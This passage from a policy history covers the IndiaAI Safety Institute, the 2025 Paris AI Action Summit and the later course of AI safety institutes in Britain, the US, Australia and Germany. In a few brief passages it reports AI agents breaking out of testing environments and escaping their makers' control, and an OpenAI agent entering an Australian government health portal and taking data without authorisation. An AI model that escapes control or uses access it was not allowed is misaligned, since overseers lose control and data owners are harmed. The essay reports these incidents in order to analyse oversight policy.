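The second call for projects took longer. The government announced the results on 7 October 2025, almost ten months after opening the call. It had received more than 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), and Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* reported that it had chosen five, covering deepfake detection, bias and security testing. Digital Futures Lab and Karya would work on gender bias in AI for agriculture, a problem that matters a great deal in India and that an institute in London or San Francisco would probably never examine. The five brought the Safe and Trusted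 pillar's total from eight projects to 13.

### "Has instituted" and "being established"

Over the following year Indian officials described the institute sometimes as a working body and sometimes as a plan. In November 2025 the government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee under the computer scientist B. Ravindran. The committee wrote that the Mission "has instituted" the institute, which would supply the expertise to carry out research, draft standards and test the safety of AI systems. This was a larger role than the one announced in January, when Vaishnaw had mentioned tools and research but not standards. It was also closer to what Araujo and colleagues had found the first institutes doing.

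The government's principal scientific adviser published a white paper on techno-legal governance in January 2026. According to *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), an AI Governance Group would coordinate policy, the institute would evaluate and test AI systems, and a national database would record incidents. This division was sensible on paper because it separated testing from policymaking. It also partly answered O'Brien, since an institute that tests systems for a policy group is closer to an adviser than to a regulator.

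The wording changed in February 2026, when India hosted the next AI summit. In Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary dated 15 February, the government said that the guidelines recommended the "establishment" of three new national institutions, including the institute. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) used the present tense again, saying that the institute "is working" to build safety and trust.

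One of the other bodies had been formed by April. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that a new AI Governance and Economic Group would press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots. The group appears to be the governance group from the guidelines under a longer name.

The institute was still being set up eighteen months after Vaishnaw's announcement. On 29 July 2026, Prasada gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house, a written reply on the Mission's progress, reporting 58 approved centres of excellence, 543 approved data laboratories and 686 fellowships. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) adds that a safety institute "is being established" as a hub for Indian research and development.

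These statements are easier to reconcile if "the institute" can mean either the network of funded projects or the hub. The projects exist, so an official who means the network can truthfully say that the institute is working. The hub, with its own organisation and mandate, still did not exist in the summer of 2026. Prasada's answer to parliament is better evidence of the hub's status, since ministers have to be more careful there than in a magazine.

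### Calls for an institute in the autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents abroad broke out of their testing environments in several incidents, which made the missing hub more noticeable. In September, Ravindran, whose committee had written that the institute already existed, published *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026) with Jayat Joshi. They blamed unchecked training runs for the agents' behaviour and called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access. A few days later, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described a renewed debate over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing.

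Hindustan Times published the opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) on 1 October, twenty months after the government had announced one. It argued that if India waited, other countries would define AI safety for the developing world. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) wanted Indian rules on deepfakes, cyber-attacks and other AI risks. In the press, fear of too little regulation had largely replaced the 2024 fear that an institute would bring too much.

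The Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, confirmed at a telecoms conference in New Delhi on 7 October that the institute was incomplete. He said that 13 projects were in place and that the Mission meant to add more after the institute's "formal constitution". The number of projects had not changed since the results of the second call exactly a year earlier. The lack of a formal body was therefore delaying work as well as causing confusion about the institute's status.

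According to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026), Shrivastava also objected to the United States and China settling AI safety rules between themselves. The two governments had agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. India would have a stronger case for joining such talks if it had test results to bring. In the same report, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. IIT Jodhpur is itself one of the grant-holders, with the unlearning grant that appears first on the ministry's list. His criticism is fairly severe because the institute's stated purpose was to build Indian tools from Indian data.

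The government was meanwhile moving towards regulation. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, had said there was a growing global consensus that AI could not remain completely unregulated. According to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he noted that even the United States, once the most vocal opponent of rules, now restricted access to some frontier models. He wanted guardrails that would not stifle innovation.

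On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, and The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) listed safety, deepfakes and harm to users among its subjects. A year earlier he had contrasted India with countries that respond to AI with legislation. The new framework may still rely mostly on technology, but any rule about dangerous models will require someone to test them, and the institute is the obvious candidate.

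The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in the most advanced models. Ravindran's committee had expected the institute's work to include following such models and helping the government address risks "as they emerge".

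## What the Paris summit put on display

Both institutes were less than two weeks old when the Paris summit opened at the Grand Palais on 10 February 2025. The co-chairs had every opportunity to show them, with guests from over 100 countries, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, and a week of events around the summit.

### Safety as part of one theme in five

France changed the summits' purpose as well as their name. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from the US–India business group USISPF, treats the dropping of the word "safety" as a sign of a wider change in tone, with much less about reducing risks and more about opportunity. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI.

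The French foreign ministry divided the programme into five themes, and the law firm Akin summarised their aims in Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*:

- public interest AI, to build open infrastructure that benefits society
- the future of work, to encourage uses of AI that raise productivity and well-being
- innovation and culture, to support AI companies alongside other industries, especially the creative ones
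- trust in AI, to build trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security
- global governance of AI, to shape an effective framework for it

The summit treated safety as part of its trust theme, which Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, ran with representatives of more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls safety and security central to trust, and trust a prerequisite for the summit's overarching aim of AI in the public interest. The organisers promised results on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, and the manipulation of information. They also planned to review companies' earlier safety commitments and to discuss ethics and discrimination.

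The organisers therefore kept safety on the agenda, but as a means to wider use of AI. The French economy ministry had justified INESIA in almost the same way ten days earlier. An institute meant to build trust through evaluation would have suited Poupard's theme well.

### Investment, a foundation and a coalition

Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, closed the first day by announcing €109 billion of French and foreign private investment in France, much of it for data centres. It was the largest figure of the summit. He considered it equal in scale to recent American plans, relative to the size of the two markets, and he promoted French nuclear power with the phrase "plug, baby, plug". He told the investors that France would streamline its procedures, as it had done to rebuild Notre-Dame.

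Clara Chappaz, the AI minister, told the foreign affairs committee of the lower house in March that €50 billion would come through a partnership with the United Arab Emirates. The other investors included Brookfield of Canada and Fluidstack of Britain, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing deputy, objected that private pledges that gave the state so small a role were not a strategy. He also noted that the Emirati fund was an investor in Stargate, the American data centre project led by OpenAI. Chappaz replied that France needed the computing power and should not dwell on who paid for it.

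The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a further €200 billion for AI across the EU. Of this, €50 billion was to be public money, including €20 billion for very large centres to train models.

The main result in the public interest theme was Current AI, a foundation with public and private backers and an initial €400 million. It would fund AI projects with a high social impact and the tools needed to build open models. The summit's final statement refers to a public-interest platform and "incubator", and lists Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia as its founding members.

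France also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, 11 other countries and five international organisations, according to *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). India also joined, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, which Climate Action reported would open on 10 April.

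Of these results, the foundation had money and backers, while the investment figure was a sum of private plans that would take years to carry out. The hosts were evidently willing to list unfinished projects, so the institutes' unreadiness can't by itself explain why the hosts would leave them off.

### The final statement and its signatories

On 11 February, the French presidency's press office issued the participants' joint text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six numbered paragraphs. The signatories set priorities such as making AI more accessible, avoiding concentrated markets, and protecting the environment. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities.

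The summit statement discusses safety mostly in its fifth paragraph, where the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is the risk to information integrity. They do not mention loss of control, cyber-attacks or biological weapons, although Bletchley was called partly to discuss such dangers.

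Counts of the countries that signed differ. Business Standard (2025) counted 58, plus the European Union and the African Union. The presidency's list also numbers 58 countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the total is 57, including the Vatican. The list also has 15 organisations, among them the UN, the European Commission, Hugging Face and Inria. Climate Action later counted 61 countries, so some governments probably signed after the first list came out. A deputy in Chappaz's hearing claimed that more than 100 had signed, apparently confusing signatories with participants.

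China signed, as did every founding member of the International Network of safety institutes except the two pioneers, the United States and Britain.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

British officials gave two reasons for not signing the summit declaration, national security and "global governance", according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. A minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was siding with the United States. The official reasons are consistent with the declaration, which has little about security and contains no new governance mechanism beyond a promise to support UN discussions. But they don't show that Britain refused to sign because it wanted a stronger commitment to safety. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend the summit, and his AI plan put innovation first and barely mentioned safety.

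French politicians had their own explanations. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, thought that the United States wanted to keep its lead whatever the consequences and that Britain wanted room to advance. Chappaz was more diplomatic, pointing out that Britain had played a large part in the preparations, and she still hoped to win it over.

Vice-President JD Vance stated the American objections most clearly in his speech to the assembled leaders on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted American AI to remain the standard for the world, and he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship, and he promised that American workers would benefit from it.

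Vance argued that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He criticised European rules on online platforms and data protection for what they cost American companies. He suspected that large firms asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and he warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian states.

Given these views, he could hardly have signed a text about inclusive governance and sustainability, even though it contained little on safety. Le Gall called the speech part of an ideological war. Chappaz answered that companies that wanted to grow in Europe would have to follow European rules.

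Vance's speech is also relevant to the institutes, because a host who wanted American goodwill and American investment in data centres had little to gain by presenting a new safety institute to this audience. But the speech can't explain why safety had already become a smaller part of the programme, since the organisers had chosen their five themes long before Vance took office, and work on them had begun in the summer of 2024.

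### Looking for the institutes in the summit's texts

The final statement doesn't mention INESIA, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, or AI safety institutes in general, nor does it mention their International Network. It does acknowledge many existing initiatives, including those from the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the G7. In Seoul nine months earlier, ministers had affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes.

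A joint statement with dozens of signatories would not normally single out one country's new agency, and there was little time to add INESIA. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that EU governments began approving the text on 5 February and finished the next evening, less than a week after the French announcement. The omission of INESIA is therefore weak evidence of what the hosts wanted. The omission of all AI safety institutes is stronger evidence, since the negotiators knew the subject well, needed only one clause to mention it, and did include observatories on energy and jobs.

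INESIA, having no legal personality, couldn't have signed the statement itself, but its member Inria did.

Macron could more easily have mentioned the institute in his speech on the evening of 10 February, since he needed nobody's agreement. He talked about data centres, talent, energy, simpler rules and European companies buying European technology, but not about INESIA or its Indian counterpart. He urged his listeners to choose France and Europe for AI, saying "this is exactly what this summit is about". He left smart regulation and the protection of the public interest to the next day's session with heads of state and government. A safety institute would have fitted better there than in an appeal to investors, so its omission from the speech should not carry too much weight.

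The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke at that session. He began his opening address, published by PMIndia, with an example of bias. He said an image generator asked for a person writing with their left hand will probably draw one using the right, because right-handed writers dominate the training data. He called for global standards that address risks and build trust. He also mentioned India's work on a language model suited to the country's diversity, shared computing power for start-ups and researchers, and applications for the public good.

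These correspond to three of the four announcements that Ashwini Vaishnaw, his IT minister, had made in New Delhi on 30 January. Modi left out the fourth, the safety institute. This omission is more significant than the institute's absence from the joint statement, because the speech was about AI in India as well as the world, came twelve days after the announcement, and touched on risk, trust and "techno-legal" solutions. Whoever drafted it seems to have drawn on the same set of achievements as Vaishnaw and decided that the institute could be left out.

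In his second speech, *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit* (2025), Modi welcomed the new "AI Foundation" and a "Council for Sustainable AI" and offered to host the next summit. He again did not mention an institute. The Embassy of India in Paris highlighted the language model and the offer to host in *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Modi and Macron had another opportunity to promise cooperation between their new safety institutes on 12 February, when they issued a joint statement on relations between their countries, but they did not name either institute. PMIndia (2025) published the full statement, whose 31 paragraphs cover subjects from submarines to museums. In the paragraph on technology, the two leaders launched a joint roadmap on "safe, open, secure and trustworthy" AI and welcomed Indian start-ups at a Paris incubator and the wider use of India's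 payment system in France.

India and France signed a separate declaration on AI the same day. According to NewsDrum's *India, France seek to ensure standards governing AI use reflect democratic values* (2025), they wanted rules for AI that reflected democratic values and respected human rights, privacy and intellectual property. The article doesn't mention an institute.

Poor contact between the two teams can't have been the reason, because the officials who could have connected the Indian institute with the summit were already helping to run it. Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission and had attended Vaishnaw's event, chaired the summit's working group on governance with the French diplomat Henri Verdier. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* described seven months of work with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and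 ten civil society groups. The work covered safety frameworks, among other subjects.

### What the French government told its own public

The French government did display INESIA, but mainly to a French audience. The prime minister presented it as a European first in the 6 February press kit of the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle. The committee also tied the national strategy to announcements that Macron would make at the summit. The summit's own press kit, written for an international audience, devotes four pages to France's strengths in AI but doesn't mention INESIA. The organisers may simply have finished those pages before 31 January.

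On 18 March, five weeks after the summit, Chappaz opened her hearing in the Assemblée nationale with a long account of what Paris had achieved. She listed the final statement, Current AI, the sustainability coalition, the €109 billion and the European plan, but not INESIA, which she had announced herself.

The French institute came up only because a right-wing deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, asked what resources it would have and whether it would be merely a small observatory. Chappaz answered that the government had created it on the eve of the summit. She said that pooling existing institutes avoided the cost of another body, but she gave no budget or staff numbers.

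Of the statements by French ministers in these texts, her answer comes closest to linking the institute with the summit. But "on the eve of" only gives the timing and doesn't present the summit as the reason for the institute. If she had seen INESIA as something France created for the summit, her opening list would have been the obvious place to claim credit for it.

The hosts gave INESIA some prominence and the Indian institute almost none. Britain had made the launch of its institute a centrepiece of the Bletchley summit, whereas France mentioned INESIA in publicity before the Paris summit and then focused on investment at the event itself. One reason may be that an institute pooled from existing bodies would have attracted little attention beside €109 billion in investment.

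### The safety work that did appear

The most substantial piece of safety work was finished before the summit began. The first full International AI Safety Report, commissioned after Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025, a day before India announced its institute and two days before France did. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit*, the organisers had scheduled it for discussion under the trust theme. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group of about 100 experts who wrote it. They sorted the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and described where scientists disagreed.

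The final statement doesn't mention this report, the main scientific product of the summit series, although governments had asked for it and waited more than a year for it. Since the drafters left out the report as well as the institutes, they were probably avoiding safety in general rather than these two bodies in particular.

ANSSI made the most practical contribution with its 7 February paper on cyber risks. Nineteen international partners co-signed it, which gave it wider official support than INESIA's four members could have given it alone. The agency started from the fact that an AI system is also software, with suppliers, connections and ordinary weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Attackers can also corrupt a model's training data, extract confidential information from the model or feed it misleading inputs. The co-signatories advised organisations to limit a system's autonomy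 according to the risks of its task. On 11 February, between 250 and 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts were due to rehearse their response to such incidents in a half-day crisis exercise.

The existing institutes in Singapore and Japan also presented joint work with other members of the International Network. They had tested whether models' safeguards held up in ten languages. The tests drew far less attention than the investment pledges, but they directly continued the pilot exercise in San Francisco and were the sort of work that France and India said their own institutes would do.

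A group of Chinese experts also presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside the summit in February 2025, as the country's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Because it was not a government testing office like the British institute, and China was not in the International Network, it only loosely fits the definition of an AI safety institute and is better counted separately from the other announcements around Paris.

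Still, its organisers presented a new safety body to the summit's international audience, which the French and Indian governments did not do. They had good reason to, since a country outside the Network needed some way to be recognised in these discussions, while France already had a seat in the Network.

### Missed opportunity or overdue correction

Critics thought the hosts had abandoned the summits' original purpose. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that the final statement's treatment of safety came close to undoing Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected that within a few years AI systems could do the work of a country of exceptionally capable people, and he wanted governments to treat the security risks and economic upheaval with more urgency. Anthropic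 sells AI and benefits from being seen as the careful company, but the final statement does contain almost nothing about the dangers of such systems.

Defenders of the summit said it had rebalanced the debate about AI. In an article on eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the writer conceded that the missing American and British signatures could look like a diplomatic failure, but called the summit a success because it had moved the debate away from Bletchley's concentration on AI risk and towards innovation, development and the public good. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made the moral case for this shift in his Paris speech, published by the United Nations, where he warned that a few companies and countries held most of the power over AI while most developing nations were left out.

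According to the organisers, only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. A government in the second group may well find a debate about frontier models built in California less pressing than jobs, or whether AI works in its own languages. India had long argued along these lines, and Modi did so again when he talked about access for the Global South.

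The defenders are right that the earlier agenda was too narrow for a meeting of 100 countries, but their argument only justifies adding subjects, and the summit also removed some. A paragraph on testing the most capable models would have taken nothing away from Current AI or the coalition, and the two co-chairs could have mentioned their new institutes in it. Three days after the summit closed, the British government removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

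## Institutes after Paris in Britain, the United States and Australia

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the speech, mentioned the Paris summit only to note that Kyle was speaking "just days after the conclusion" of it. The reasons given for the new name were national security, crime and economic growth.

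The government almost certainly decided on the change before the Paris summit ended, because the announcement three days later also included a new team run jointly with the Home Office and an agreement with the AI company Anthropic. Kyle could have announced it all at the summit if he had wanted that audience, but he chose a security conference, which suited the new name better.

### Bias leaves the British remit

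The British institute would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek pointed out that when Britain launched the institute in November 2023, its stated goal was to explore all the risks, including social harms.

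Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. So the government was still working on bias, but outside the institute. These programmes don't have the institute's access to unreleased models, which makes them less able to study bias in the most advanced systems.

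The institute probably lost little when Kyle narrowed its remit, because its published tests had mostly concerned security risks from the start. This also explains how he could say in the press release that its work "won't change", and why the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security.

In his letter, Kyle said the institute would not limit itself to studying malicious uses of AI, despite the word "security" in its name. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves, and wrote that the country could not afford to ignore them. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, though the press release had not mentioned it. The letter doesn't mention the Paris summit.

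Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he had used DeepSeek, then recent news, as an example of how suddenly the technology can advance. Open models are easier for an institute without legal powers to test, because anyone can download them without the developer's permission.

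The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would start with AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and closer ties with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the American research group AI Now Institute, criticised the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities that can endanger national security. The criticism is fair as a warning about military use, but the government had described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier models.

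The renaming did not weaken the institute. By October 2026 it was keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026). Growing calls for regulation put the institute in a delicate position because it depends on companies' goodwill.

### The American institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation

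The Trump administration renamed the American institute less than four months after Kyle's speech. At the end of May 2025, it still planned to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In an early draft of the announcement, the institute's responsibilities were largely unchanged. Axios also reported that the institute had been left out of the Paris summit.

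On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The old institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, so the complaint makes more sense as a signal to companies that the new administration would not use testing as a first step towards rules. Neither Lutnick nor his department mentioned a summit.

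The department gave the centre six tasks:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition
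- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors
- coordinate testing with other agencies, among them the defence and energy departments and the intelligence community
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international AI standards

Much of this continued the old institute's work. Before the change, the institute had set up a taskforce with several other agencies to test models for national security risks. The taskforce continued after the change and had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

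The bigger changes were the attention to rivals and the diplomatic task. A scientific body that must also argue against other countries' rules will find it harder to persuade those countries that its measurements are neutral. The department also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list is fairly close to the British one, but the department made no statement like Kyle's about dangers from the models themselves.

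### The American centre at the end of 2026

The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. President Trump wanted the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) traces the change to an executive order in September. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (first published in 2017) had the new wording by 30 September 2026.

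CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of a decision about vocabulary across the whole federal government, and no summit was involved. Its duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's leadership was a more serious problem. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

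It was also still receiving $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. It had reviewed GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, but no more reports followed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared the administration might alter or hold back findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, but outsiders can't judge whether anyone has altered findings unless the centre publishes them.

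The White House also kept other testing plans private. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the text. Later that month, after AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration did not say how it would check what the companies did.

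The centre was still contributing to research. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first test from a partnership it had announced with the institute in February 2025. The government had chosen the subject. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same procedure can often make a useful substance or a dangerous one. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about two thirds right.

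The more worrying result was that models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although Scale had expected them to. They usually answered even when they had identified that a question might have a harmful use. Governments set up safety institutes to produce findings like this, and the American institute, under its new name, had helped to produce this one. But Scale published the results, and its head of policy offered to build more such tests in any field the government cared about. With a budget of $10 million a year, the centre may have to accept a lot of this help.

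Members of Congress have considered establishing the centre in law. A draft bill of 22 June 2026 from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST within 60 days of enactment. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to reshape the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did.

### Australia's institute begins in its National AI Week

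Australia kept the word "safety" in the name of its institute. Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced it on 25 November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025). They said that Australia had much to gain from adopting AI but needed to protect people from malign uses, and that the institute would give the public confidence in the technology. The governing Labor Party had promised such a body before the last election, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025).

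The ministers didn't mention a summit, and the only event they named was Australia's National AI Week, which was then under way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, shows that in choosing the day, officials noted it would coincide with an industry association's AI event at the National Press Club and come a week before the government's National AI Plan. The Paris summit had ended more than nine months earlier, and the New Delhi summit was almost three months away.

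The same officials did tell ministers that the institute would reaffirm Australia's commitment to international cooperation as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. They also expected a meeting of the International Network in San Diego on 4 and 5 December to help make the institute known abroad. The summits were therefore part of Australia's justification for the institute, but they didn't determine its timing. The obligation can't have been pressing either, since Australia had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent eighteen months earlier and had been in the Network for a year without an institute.

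The department's figures are A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Australian Labor Party's *National AI Plan* gives the first figure as A$29.9 million, presumably because of rounding. The continuing funding means that the institute won't have to justify its existence again when the first grant runs out. India's institute, by contrast, depends on a programme with an end date.

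The institute is a branch of the department, with four teams that track emerging risks, test advanced systems, advise government agencies, and monitor how regulators respond to risks reported to them. Ministers first said it would be operational by early 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The department planned to be running its own tests of frontier models by 30 April, and in February it still expected the institute to be operational from that month.

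The ministers' claim in the announcement that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law" was misleading. Three months later the department told Charlton that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. It could advise a regulator that a product seemed to break the law, but it couldn't act against the company itself.

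By 2026 Australia's AI Safety Institute had its own technical specialists and memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies. It was also working with the country's signals intelligence agency and CSIRO, the national science agency. Its list of joint tests includes one on whether AI agents leak data or can be used for fraud, but Australia had taken part in some of the joint testing before the institute existed.

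The lack of enforcement powers soon became a political problem. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and named the breach as the reason, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). The regulator would enforce legal standards on every frontier company operating in Australia, with fines and a duty to report incidents quickly.

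The regulator would have the powers the institute lacks. The two could work well together, because a regulator needs somebody to tell it whether a company's safeguards work. But companies may become more careful about what they show an institute in the same government as the regulator.

### Germany starts inside two existing agencies

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI Safety and Security Institute. The government announced it on 31 August, more than six months after the New Delhi summit. The council was mainly concerned with the cybersecurity challenges that advanced models pose for Germany, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*.

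They also write that the decision implements Germany's commitment under the Seoul Statement of Intent. But Germany had signed that statement two years earlier, and it did not require Germany to create an institute, so the concern about cybersecurity explains the timing better.

The German institute began as a "virtual" body, like India's, with staff and resources from the federal cybersecurity office for security questions and the federal network agency for safety. Unlike the French and Indian governments, the German government had this core running before it formally announced the institute. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that the core was already at work and in contact with counterparts in France and Britain.

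The institute is not meant to regulate, although both of its host agencies do. Interest groups want it clearly separated from those agencies so that developers will trust it with their models. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making it a state-owned limited company. The government planned to widen the institute's remit in a second phase but had not settled its legal form, exact scope or permanent location.

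### The International Network drops "safety"

At its San Diego meeting in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the government didn't mention a summit.

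The new name fits the members better in one respect, since the British and American bodies had by then dropped "safety" from their names and France's had never fully matched the label. A network devoted to measurement can include all of them even if they disagree about which dangers matter.

In February 2026 the members set out their purpose in a joint statement, which appeared as the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They wanted to strengthen the science behind the evaluation of AI, so that countries would have shared ways to understand these systems. They agreed that:

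- evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it
- others should in principle be able to repeat the test
- results should include estimates of uncertainty
- tests should take account of different languages and cultures, since safeguards may not work equally well everywhere

This advice is sound, if modest, and follows from the members' first joint exercise, in which small differences in method had changed the results. Their open questions are more revealing, including whether an evaluation should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real-world harm. Safety institutes would have found the answer fairly obvious, but it is a real question for a group concerned with measurement, because some tests only establish how well a model performs.

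The British government had talked about trust, but the American centre said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), dated 13 February, that it took part in the same work to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two governments can still agree on how to report a test result, and a technical agenda makes it easier to set their disagreements aside.

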